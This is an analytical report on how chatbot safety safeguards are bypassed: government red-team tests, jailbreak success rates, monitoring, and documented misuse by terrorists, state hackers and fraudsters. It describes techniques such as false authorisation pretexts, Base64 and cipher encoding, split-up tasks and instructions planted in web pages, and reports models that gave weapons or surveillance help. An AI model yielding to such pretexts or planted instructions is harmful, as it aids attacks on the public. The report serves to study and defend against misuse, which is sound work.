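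The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits and investigations for Congress, tested four consumer chatbots in spring 2026 and published the results on 18 November as report GAO-27-108814. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) explains that the agency used survey and web-traffic data to choose Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. The agency then randomly assigned two of them to a scenario involving a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two to a scenario involving an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm.

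All four chatbots refused at first. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026), the investigators then used role play, Base64 and ciphers, harmful requests disguised as legitimate ones, and conversations that approached the goal in small, harmless-looking steps. They obtained usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours. The GAO noted that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

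The GAO's investigators got past the safeguards with a mixture of known techniques, including encoding and gradual conversations. The GAO withheld its prompts, and press accounts give no success rate for any single technique, so encoding may have produced most of the information the investigators obtained or little of it.

The GAO called the plans "largely viable" after research, site visits and consultations with experts. Kevin Walsh, who directs the agency's information technology and cybersecurity audits, told the news site Cybernews that a bomb squad commander had confirmed that a device would detonate. He also said that the bomb plans were "free of hallucinations", while the grid plans had some problems (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, 2026).

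Other coverage suggests the bomb plans had faults too. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) lists inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and an attack date that didn't match any scheduled event. Homeland Security News Wire reports that both bomb plans gave an exact date, so the wrong date may well have come from one of them. The investigators didn't test every instruction, and the GAO said it had assessed whether the information could assist planning, not whether an attack would succeed.

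It is also unclear how much the chatbots contributed to the plans. As MeriTalk notes, the investigators combined the chatbots' answers with outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI complained that the GAO hadn't consistently separated these contributions, and Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots were any more useful than an ordinary internet search. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring any gain in speed was outside its investigation's scope. The test therefore provides little evidence about uplift.

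All four companies' chatbots failed the GAO's test, while two companies' models withstood FAR.AI's. These results can both be right because the tests differed. The GAO tested consumer versions from the spring, and its investigators could spend hours adjusting their approach and needed only one plan from each chatbot. FAR.AI tested newer flagship models with fixed attacks and counted only those attacks that worked across most of a domain. The GAO warned against comparing the four platforms because it had run few trials and given them different scenarios.

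The companies say they have improved their safeguards since the spring. OpenAI sent the requests behind 325 of the reviewed responses to its newer GPT-6 Astra model and reported more refusals and safer alternatives. OpenAI ran this test itself, and the test only shows how the newer model handles old requests. Someone who was refused would probably try something else.

### Break rates per attempt

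The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, tests the chemical and biological safeguards of 54 models. It measures how hard they are to bypass mainly by the probability that one jailbreak attempt obtains help with chemical or biological weapons. An attempt may be a single message or a longer conversation.

Among the newest closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rates, at 1.4 per cent for chemical and 2.9 per cent for biological misuse. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon had rates of 5.7 and 6.2 per cent. All three of the newest models with published figures had a higher rate for biological than for chemical misuse, although FAR.AI had found biology the best defended domain a few months earlier. The two organisations used different models, requests and attacks, so the difference in results doesn't show that biological safeguards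 have weakened.

Open-weight models generally did worse than closed ones across the tracker, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. In a public contest that Gray Swan held in November, attempts succeeded 0.3 per cent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest model to break, and 11.4 per cent of the time against NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest. The contest counts every message as an attempt, so its rates aren't directly comparable with those of the chemical and biological tests.

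Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public evaluations and controls what they report. It also runs private evaluations for AI laboratories, and it developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with NVIDIA, whose models appear in the rankings. The chemical and biological tests aren't among those 12. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

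### What repetition does to a small rate

A rate of 1.4 per cent sounds low, but nothing obliges an attacker to stop after one attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. The probability that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

At GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical success rate of 1.4 per cent per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.986^50, or about 51 per cent. The table shows the result of the same formula for each published rate.

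| Model and domain | One attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical | 1.4% | 13% | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, biological | 2.9% | 25% | 77% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, chemical | 2.3% | 21% | 69% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, biological | 3.3% | 29% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, chemical | 5.7% | 44% | 95% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, biological | 6.2% | 47% | 96% |

The formula works only if every attempt has the same chance of success whatever happened before, which isn't true of real attempts. An average success rate of 1.4 per cent could mean that every attack works 1.4 per cent of the time, or that 10 per cent of attacks work 14 per cent of the time and the rest never work. In the second case, picking one attack at random and repeating it 50 times would give about a 10 per cent chance of success. Picking a new attack at random each time would raise the chance to 51 per cent.

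Simply repeating a harmful request rarely got past the safeguards in FAR.AI's tests. Timm and colleagues sent each of 360 harmful requests to each model ten times without any jailbreak. Claude Fable 5 never gave a harmful answer. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each gave a harmful answer to one request, and Grok 4.5 did so for 15, seven of which were about radiological and nuclear threats.

Success also depends on who is trying. In Gray Swan's public red-teaming of 26 models, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, of which 2.8 per cent broke a model's safeguards. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, ever succeeded, and they averaged 133 breaks each. If every message had an independent 2.8 per cent chance of success, anyone who sent 200 would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. Some participants were therefore probably much better at it than others, though many of those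 who never succeeded may have given up early.

Later attempts can also be more likely to succeed than earlier ones, because a skilled person learns from each refusal and changes the approach. The formula doesn't include this learning. iAfrica reports that chemical and biological safeguards weakened under sustained pressure in Gray Swan's tracker.

### What account monitoring changes

A hosted provider can watch for repeated harmful requests and suspend the account that sends them, which limits the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failed attempt leads to a suspension with probability *q*. The probability of a success before a suspension, if the person never gives up, is:

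p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

With *p* at 1.4 per cent and an invented *q* of 5 per cent, a person who keeps trying under monitoring has about a 22 per cent chance of success. Without monitoring, they would succeed eventually. If they stop after 50 attempts, monitoring lowers their chance from 51 to about 21 per cent.

An attacker can undo much of this by opening new accounts. Three accounts with up to 50 attempts each would bring the chance back to about 51 per cent, assuming the provider didn't connect them. The protection therefore depends largely on how easily a suspended user can return and whether the provider recognises the same person or method. If the provider's monitor can't decode encoded requests, failed attempts may never count against the account.

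Monitoring would also push the cost of a jailbreak above FAR.AI's figures. On Grok 4.5, a random search has to try about 16 combinations to find one universal jailbreak. FAR.AI's first round tested each combination on 40 requests across the five domains, so even this cheap search involves about 640 harmful requests. A provider that reviewed accounts would have many chances to notice these requests before the attacker had spent $58.

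Account suspensions can come too late. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI suspended accounts that made such requests, but some users had already received step-by-step guides. IBTimes UK reports that in the GAO's test, one company suspended an investigator's account after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, but the auditors couldn't tell whether this was a safety measure or an error.

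## Who could misuse these bypasses and what recorded cases show

The people who got past safeguards in those tests were researchers, auditors and contest entrants. Real offenders have mostly used simpler methods: lying about their purpose, using stolen accounts or splitting a harmful job into harmless-looking pieces. There is no sign that any of the cases below depended on an encoded request.

The table compares six groups who might want such a bypass. Its entries are judgements based largely on the cases in this section, because nobody has surveyed these groups.

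| Group | Aim | Skill and budget | Exposure to detection | Likely alternative to an encoded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious users and hobbyists | Novelty, status, uncensored answers | Mixed skill, little money | They risk little more than a suspended account | Prompts shared online |
| Lone offenders | A single attack, or publicity for it | Usually low skill, little money | High if they use a personal account | Search engines, ordinary questions |
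| Fraudsters and other criminals | Money | Anything from novice to expert; they can steal what they need | Stolen accounts hide who they are | False pretexts, criminal tools |
| Extremist groups | Weapons, planning, propaganda | A few trained users, group funds | Spread over several accounts | False pretexts, another chatbot |
| State-backed operators | Spying, surveillance, weapons | High skill, large budgets | Providers look for them, but they can replace accounts | Split-up tasks, resellers, their own models |
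| Third parties | Data or control from someone else's assistant | Moderate skill, little money | Low, because the victim's account does the work | Hidden instructions in plain text |

### Hobbyists and lone offenders

Most people who trade jailbreaks probably mean no harm. Open Measures, which monitors fringe online platforms, found jailbreakers mainly on 4chan, Discord and Telegram, according to IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*. Ciphers appeal to people who like puzzles, so hobbyists may well use encodings more than any other group. But somebody else could misuse what they publish. FAR.AI took most of its techniques from public sources, which offenders can also read. The Indian Express reports that other jailbreakers keep their discoveries private so that AI companies can't fix them.

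A lone offender usually has little money and nobody to teach him, and may not need a jailbreak. According to DW, a 16-year-old wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help before stabbing classmates at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025. Chatbots routinely help people write essays, but instructions for a weapon are harder to get, and someone who obtained them through a cipher would still have to judge alone whether they were correct.

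### Fraudsters and other criminals

AI Frontiers states, without naming anyone, that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. The best-documented candidate is bandcampro, a Russian-speaking fraudster whose exposed server is the subject of Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona*. He ran a Telegram channel posing as an American patriot and used Google's Gemini to write posts, manage servers and guess passwords. He claimed to be an authorised security tester to get past Gemini's safeguards.

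He also wrote his prompts in Russian, which the security company considers a second reason the safeguards failed. This is the closest the case comes to an encoding, but Russian was his own language and is widely spoken. The analysis doesn't separate the effect of the language from that of the lie.

The operation cost him almost nothing because he used 73 Gemini API keys that were probably stolen. An API key is a password that lets software use a model at the key owner's expense. He broke into 29 website administrator accounts and at least one company, and emptied at least one victim's cryptocurrency wallets. Trend Micro partly credits the jailbroken model for his 17,000 subscribers, but he started the channel in 2021 and only began using AI for it in September 2025. His own cryptocurrency token earned no meaningful returns.

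A second person who might misuse these bypasses calls himself Trim. According to Cyber Security News' *Russian Hacker Jailbreaks Claude*, which relies on the security company Cato, he appeared on a Russian-language crime forum in March 2026 and shared ways to make Claude treat attacks as authorised research. The pretext was much the same as bandcampro's.

Such pretexts work because the same request can be legitimate. The Indian Express reports that researchers at the security firm LayerX found Claude would attack a computer network if they said they were testing the network's defences. Blocking every such request would also stop companies from testing their own networks. Even a service that decoded every message perfectly would still have to decide whether to believe the sender.

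Other criminals spread their work across several accounts to hide its scale. OpenAI (2025) banned a group of accounts, apparently run by one Russian-speaking operator, that had used ChatGPT to develop and refine malware. Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors exploiting ChatGPT* describes another OpenAI case, ScopeCreep, in which Russian-speaking attackers opened accounts with temporary email addresses and used each for a single conversation to make one small improvement to their malware.

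Stolen keys make an attacker's traffic appear to come from a paying customer, which a cipher can't do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist breached at least 14 of 42 targets and took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions. Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations.

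Criminals can also buy a bypass. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground markets sell jailbroken and custom models. Group-IB, a security company, counted 251 dark-web posts offering or seeking jailbreaks by the end of September 2025, almost twice as many as in all of 2024. The count doesn't show how many of the jailbreaks worked, and buyers often don't get what they pay for. AI-Radar's *State-Sponsored Hackers Enhance Cyberattacks with AI*, which summarises a Google report, says that Xanthorox, a supposedly custom criminal AI, ran on several commercial products. Anthropic found a reseller of cheap Claude access that gave customers a different model and stole their login details.

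### Boko Haram's trained users

In a study published by the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy in July 2026, Antonia Juelich claims that Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak chatbots. She held 57 interviews with 27 former members in northeast Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. They described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots to refine explosives, identify captured weapons, plan attacks and review them afterwards.

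Foreign jihadists trained selected commanders in person between 2023 and 2025, and one session drew about 30 to 50 people. The trainers brought laptops and explained how to write prompts and get around refusals. The factions then set up AI teams, which ASIS International says had 5 to 20 members. Ordinary fighters usually had to send their questions through a commander or a team member. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that leaders limited access to control how the tools were used.

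Boko Haram members seem to have bypassed chatbot restrictions without using a cipher. Arise News' *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots To Build Bombs, Plan Attacks*, drawing on the New York Times, reports that they disguised dangerous requests as legitimate projects. When a chatbot refused, they could ask their trainers for help, and when an account was blocked, they switched to another. "Boys that have received extensive training bypass the restrictions," one former commander told Juelich.

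The study is good evidence that an armed group organised itself around chatbots, but weaker evidence of what the group gained. Former members said AI had made their bombs more powerful and taught them to attack with smaller units. These are recollections, and the study doesn't measure the improvement or claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. Some of the requests were for general information. ADF Magazine quotes Juelich as saying that users got around "some safeguards", and she didn't test the methods on the latest models.

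AI Frontiers stresses that some former members of the group were willing to use chemical or biological weapons, but HSToday notes that the group's use of AI remains conventional.

### State-backed operators and weapons programmes

Better-resourced users have repeatedly split up tasks. One Iranian operator used free Claude accounts registered to 16 organisations to build tools for spying on people in Iran. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but was less consistent when the operator split the work into ordinary web-development tasks across smaller sessions. A filter that checked messages one by one would miss the purpose of such work even if every message were in plain, readable text.

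A weapons cell in northern Yemen did something similar while writing guidance software for rockets and missiles, hiding the software's purpose and dividing the work among many sessions. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The cell then test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, because within hours the cell asked Claude what had gone wrong.

Users sometimes got past a refusal by prompting the model again. In a case linked to Chinese security bodies, Claude refused to write a weekly report on suppressing dissent, but when the user prompted it again, it gave guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control.

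In Anthropic's report, the technique most like an encoding came from an AI company trying to copy Claude. The company had Claude translate its earlier reasoning into various languages, which exposed reasoning that Anthropic tries to keep hidden. Another company with the same aim sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, and then used the few that worked in a larger operation. Both companies wanted training data, not help with a weapon, and the accusations come from a competitor. Still, the second company's search was much like FAR.AI's, and an intelligence service certainly has the resources to run a similar one.

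The available accounts of Google's and Microsoft's findings are second-hand. AI-Radar says Google found that state-sponsored hackers, like criminals, struggle to develop their own models and rely on stolen credentials to access commercial ones. OpenClawAI, an unsigned blog, says Microsoft reported that two North Korean groups used jailbroken models to write malware and create false identities. The blog is too weak a source to establish how the groups got past the safeguards.

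### Instructions planted for someone else's assistant

A third party who gets somebody else's system to carry out a request doesn't need to persuade a provider that the request is innocent. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated evaluation system. The system disclosed its credentials, including keys to several companies' models. The criminal then tried similar attacks on about thirty AI companies in four days to reach an unreleased version of Claude, but failed. Anthropic's account doesn't mention any encoding.

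*Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (Townsend, 2026) reported an August finding that encrypted instructions in web content could mislead AI assistants. Encoding may be more useful here than in most other kinds of misuse because it can hide the instruction from both filters and people who read the page. An attacker can get part of this benefit by putting plain text where people are unlikely to look.

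### What a bypass adds to the alternatives

A harmful answer gives the sender uplift only if it is better than what they could have got from a search engine, a criminal tool or a less guarded model. In a hypothetical example, a fraudster succeeds in 30 per cent of his attempts with those alternatives, and in 32 per cent when he can also use a cipher on a better model. The cipher adds 2 percentage points to his success rate, even if it gets past the safeguards every time.

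Some people switch models when one refuses. In May 2026, Anthropic investigated a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. The platform's developer set it up to send other models any requests that Claude would refuse, and wrote an automatic test that failed if such a request reached Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

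Another scientist, who was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals, kept using Claude. Anthropic's filters blocked this work on its stronger models, so the scientist had to use two weaker ones, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that their help was limited and mainly clerical. (It doesn't claim that the scientists in either case meant harm.)

The bird flu case also shows a weakness in the argument from alternatives. The scientist's alternative was poor, and a bypass for a stronger model might have helped much more. An encoding therefore matters most when a task needs abilities that only well-guarded models have, and less for tasks that almost any model can do, such as writing a phishing email.

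### Does easier access create more capable offenders?

The best evidence for this view comes from cybercrime. Anthropic argues that AI has closed much of the gap between well-resourced teams and individuals, citing the hacktivist, who did work that would once have taken several specialists. Axios describes a ransomware attack in which a single hacker used AI agents to write the attack code, steal data and negotiate with the victim. Flashpoint, which sells threat intelligence, says criminal models give unskilled attackers ready-made phishing messages and malware. If a model's refusal is the remaining obstacle, an easy bypass lets more people carry out such attacks.

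Others reply that offenders usually lack skill rather than information. The Russian security company BI.ZONE analysed more than 7,400 posts from underground forums and Telegram channels for its *Threat Zone 2026*. It concluded, as its *Dark AI* explains, that uncensored models speed up routine work for experienced attackers but can't make up for a novice's lack of expertise. Even the best scripts those models produced had critical parts that were broken or only partly worked. Check Point Research (2026) likewise found that the most effective criminals combined AI methods with knowledge of their field. However, the models BI.ZONE discusses are probably weaker than the best hosted ones, so its finding is weaker evidence about someone who has jailbroken a frontier model.

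For biology, the most direct evidence is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks modelled on work with viruses. One group could use the AI models of the time, while the other had only the internet. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent), a difference too small to be meaningful.

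The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced their chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

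Only nine participants finished in total, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate. It also tested models that are now more than a year old and didn't test jailbreaks. Its participants had a laboratory, which a lone offender would have to find. The result is a good reason not to assume that someone who gets a fluent answer about biology can do the work, but it can't show how much today's models would help.

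Each view fits a different kind of crime. An AI agent can do much of the work in a cyberattack, so the offender's own lack of skill matters less. With a bomb or a pathogen, somebody still has to handle the materials. Boko Haram already had explosives, experienced fighters and places to test its weapons, so getting a missing piece of information could help it more than it would help a beginner. Still, CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the effect of AI on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

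### What under-reporting hides

Encoded misuse may be more common than these cases suggest, because a monitor that can't decode a request may not flag it. Companies also choose which cases to publish and usually withhold the prompts. Anthropic says its examples are the most notable cases rather than typical misuse, so they can't show how common any method is.

Some activity leaves no record for the provider to examine. The platform for life scientists used a service that didn't retain users' messages. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local models, so the ban didn't affect it. AI Frontiers argues that fear of lawsuits may also discourage companies from recording what they find.

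Investigators outside the companies also have trouble detecting AI misuse. BI.ZONE's *Forbidden Hyena hacktivists use AI‑generated scripts against Russian companies* (2026) reports that fewer than 1 per cent of attacks on Russian companies in 2025 were AI-assisted, but that figure includes only attacks in which someone could tell that AI was involved. Terrorist use was similarly hard to detect. Before Juelich interviewed former fighters, public evidence came largely from propaganda and other extremist material online, which revealed little about the training sessions in Boko Haram's camps.

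## Why open-weight models pose a different problem

Anthropic's ban had no effect on the surveillance system in Mali because that system ran on local models. A safeguard works only if someone can apply it. The provider can do this for a hosted model, but who can do it for an open-weight model depends on where each copy runs.

### Who controls each copy

| Power | Model on the user's own machine | Open-weight model served by a third party | Developer's own hosted service |
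|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Only the user | The hosting company and whoever runs the application | The developer |
| Log | Only the user | The hosting company and whoever runs the application | The developer |
| Ban | Nobody | Both can close accounts | The developer |
| Patch | The developer can publish a new version, but the user can keep the old one | The hosting company can switch to a new version | The developer, for every user at once |
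| Withdraw | Nobody | The hosting company can stop serving the model, but others can carry on | The developer, though copies remain if it has published the parameters |

One model can be in all three columns. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, serves DeepSeek-V4-Pro through its own API, hosting companies sell access to it, and anyone can download it. If DeepSeek bans a customer, that customer can therefore get the same model elsewhere.

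The user's "own machine" may be a rented server, because the largest open-weight models don't fit on a home computer. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on data-centre chips in the cloud for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of the best models within a year.

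### An encoding adds little on the user's own machine

Anyone who controls the machine running an open-weight model can leave out any guard model, and anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AI Security Institute, July 2026) notes that this is often easy. Once one person has done it, they can share the altered copy with everyone else.

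In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. For each model, they searched for the tampered version that gave the most harmful answers while losing no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general ability. Every model scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 to 1, whereas Base64 requests averaged less than 0.14 in Orgad and colleagues' tests. The comparison is rough, since the models differ and 0.74 comes from the most successful of many attempts, but tampering clearly produced much more harmful content.

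Encodings tend to make answers worse, which is another reason for someone with a private copy of the model not to use them. They remain useful to people who can send text to a model but can't alter it.

### Applications that rely on the model's refusals

Suppose the library runs its help-desk chatbot on an open-weight model that it rents from a hosting company. Visitors can type whatever they like, but as with any other hosted model, they can't change the parameters or turn off a filter. If neither the library nor the hosting company has added a filter, the model's refusal training is the only obstacle to a harmful request, and that training may not cover requests encoded in Base64.

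Zico Kolter, chief scientist of Gray Swan, similarly says in iAfrica's report that companies hosting an open-weight model themselves need to know that it has "reasonable alignment built in", because nobody else will supply the safeguards.

Evidence on how well these refusals work is mixed, even for a single model. CAISI sent GLM-5.2 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. Because CAISI reports only the best jailbreak's results, its figures don't show how well encodings worked.

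The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a much worse result for the same model. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology (work that has both peaceful and harmful uses). The wording of the tasks may explain the difference, since GLM-5.2 also never refused when CAISI asked for working attack code without mentioning a malicious purpose. Someone who wants that kind of help doesn't need to encode the request if they leave out the motive.

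A hosting company may even advertise that a model doesn't refuse requests. Fireworks AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro is Redefining Security Agent Economics* promotes a version of the model that refused none of 840 security tasks. This is partly marketing, since the company sells access to the model, and defenders also need help finding vulnerabilities. But a customer who assumes the model will refuse attackers' requests could be wrong.

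Applications also need protection from instructions that third parties hide in web pages or documents. GLM-5.2 resisted all 31 public attacks of this kind that CAISI tried, but NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed within 15 attacks in 94.3 per cent of Gray Swan's tests. An application's owner therefore can't infer much about one open-weight model from another's results.

### FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro

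In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and other terrorist activity. The model refused every direct request. With a jailbreak, it gave harmful help 98 to 100 per cent of the time in every domain. The researchers report that the jailbroken model's answers kept nearly all their quality in biology, chemistry and coding, but don't say how many requests they sent.

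One of the three jailbreaks tested took about 15 minutes to prepare and always worked. The other two took 45 and 150 minutes and worked 99.6 per cent of the time.

FAR.AI describes the attackers as low-skilled because none of the methods required complicated software or expertise in machine learning. However, the attackers were its own researchers, who test safeguards professionally. The description best fits the 15-minute attack, which used a jailbreak that somebody had already posted on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on that model's successor, V4-Pro, so either DeepSeek hadn't tried to fix the weakness or its fix had failed.

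All three jailbreaks used readable text, not an encoding, to make false claims about the user's authority or about the model's rules and safety checks. The test therefore doesn't show whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro refuses requests in Base64, but an attacker had no need to encode them because plain text worked almost every time.

Nobody can patch a copy of an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded, so an encoding that jailbreaks it would keep working on that copy. Struppek and colleagues present their result as a warning about open weights, but they ran all their attacks through DeepSeek's own API, where DeepSeek could filter requests and block a jailbreak that was already public. The high success rates therefore partly reflect a failure of the hosted service, which the open release of the weights doesn't excuse.

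### How far open models trail closed ones

A hosted model's safeguards matter most when attackers can't get similar help from an unguarded model. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The uncertainty range for a single model is often wider than 8 points, so the four-month estimate is approximate.

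AISI tested models on cyberattacks. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has fewer simulations of this kind.

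| Measurement | Ability | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attacks | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

(The CAISI figures come from the release dates of the closed models that it judged most similar to GLM-5.2.)

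AISI measured a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so by its tests the gap had narrowed. Epoch AI's later estimate is higher, but it used different tests, so the gap hasn't necessarily widened again. AISI also warned that open-weight models might not soon match the large improvement in cyber ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought in April 2026. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, beat GLM-5.2 in a joint test by AISI and CAISI but was still well behind the leading US models.

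Public benchmarks may understate the capability gap between open-weight and hosted models. GLM-5.2's developer placed its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test.

### What the lag means for a hosted safeguard

Suppose a company releases a hosted model in January that could help with a new kind of cyberattack, and open-weight models trail by six months. By July, people can download a model with about the same ability and no enforceable safeguards. If nobody breaks the hosted model's safeguards before then, they have delayed this kind of misuse by six months. If somebody breaks them in March, the delay is only two months. Roughly:

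delay = the shorter of (time until someone breaks the safeguard) and (lag of open-weight models)

A stronger safeguard on a hosted model can't delay misuse of an ability for longer than open-weight models take to catch up. The high cost of jailbreaking GPT-5.6 Sol, estimated in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, therefore mainly protects abilities that open-weight models don't yet have. The safeguards are still useful because by July its developer will probably have a newer model with further abilities to protect.

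AISI calls the lag preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models to strengthen their systems. The open-weight alternative may also be cheaper once it arrives. AISI estimates that a long run of its network simulation cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

### Filtering the pretraining data

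A developer can leave dangerous material out of the pretraining data. Every copy of the model then has this protection, which doesn't depend on recognising encoded prompts because they can't extract knowledge that the model doesn't have.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They used a language model to compile a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons. Their filter kept any document with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 per cent of the pretraining documents. A small classifier could then check the rest and restore the harmless ones. The whole process used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms.

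To measure the effect safely, the researchers used multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The original questions were too easy to guess, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent, so the researchers removed those that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version that doesn't show the model the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and their general knowledge didn't suffer.

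The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier defences, which developers add after pretraining, had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Even harmless extra training on Wikipedia text undid the defences used for comparison, but it didn't weaken the filtering.

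O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps isn't many. Each of their attacks took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training material to be harder to get. Their biology material came from a wider set of datasets and tests that cost other researchers more than $200,000 to create, and a truly dangerous collection might require more expertise.

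A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone pastes into the prompt or that it finds with a search tool. Circuit breaking, a second defence, prevented this by disrupting the model's internal processing of such text. But no defence the researchers tried, alone or in combination, withstood further training and supplied text used together. They point out that anyone who can find the text can read it without a model, which limits the uplift in such cases.

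O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works for precise knowledge that appears in relatively few documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing insults or complying with harmful requests. Hacking is probably a harder case than biology, since attack code draws on ordinary programming skills that no developer would want to remove. The experiments didn't test this comparison, and they used small models that couldn't hold a conversation.

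According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), most leading AI companies already do some basic filtering of their training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that the developers who mentioned filtering hadn't explained exactly what they removed or how they checked the result. Token-level filtering aims to keep more of the useful material by removing unwanted passages instead of whole documents.

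### Later tests of filtering

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, got a much less encouraging result from filtering alone. They trained models with up to about 1 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. When they removed the most medical fifth of the training text, the largest model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as a model trained on the unfiltered text.

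That is about 1/3,000 of the text O'Brien and colleagues used, but the two experiments had different targets. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, which is probably easier than learning enough facts to answer specialist questions. Medicine is also a broad subject, so much medical knowledge may have remained in the training data. The smaller figure therefore doesn't refute the earlier study, but it does show that a claim of resistance depends heavily on the test used.

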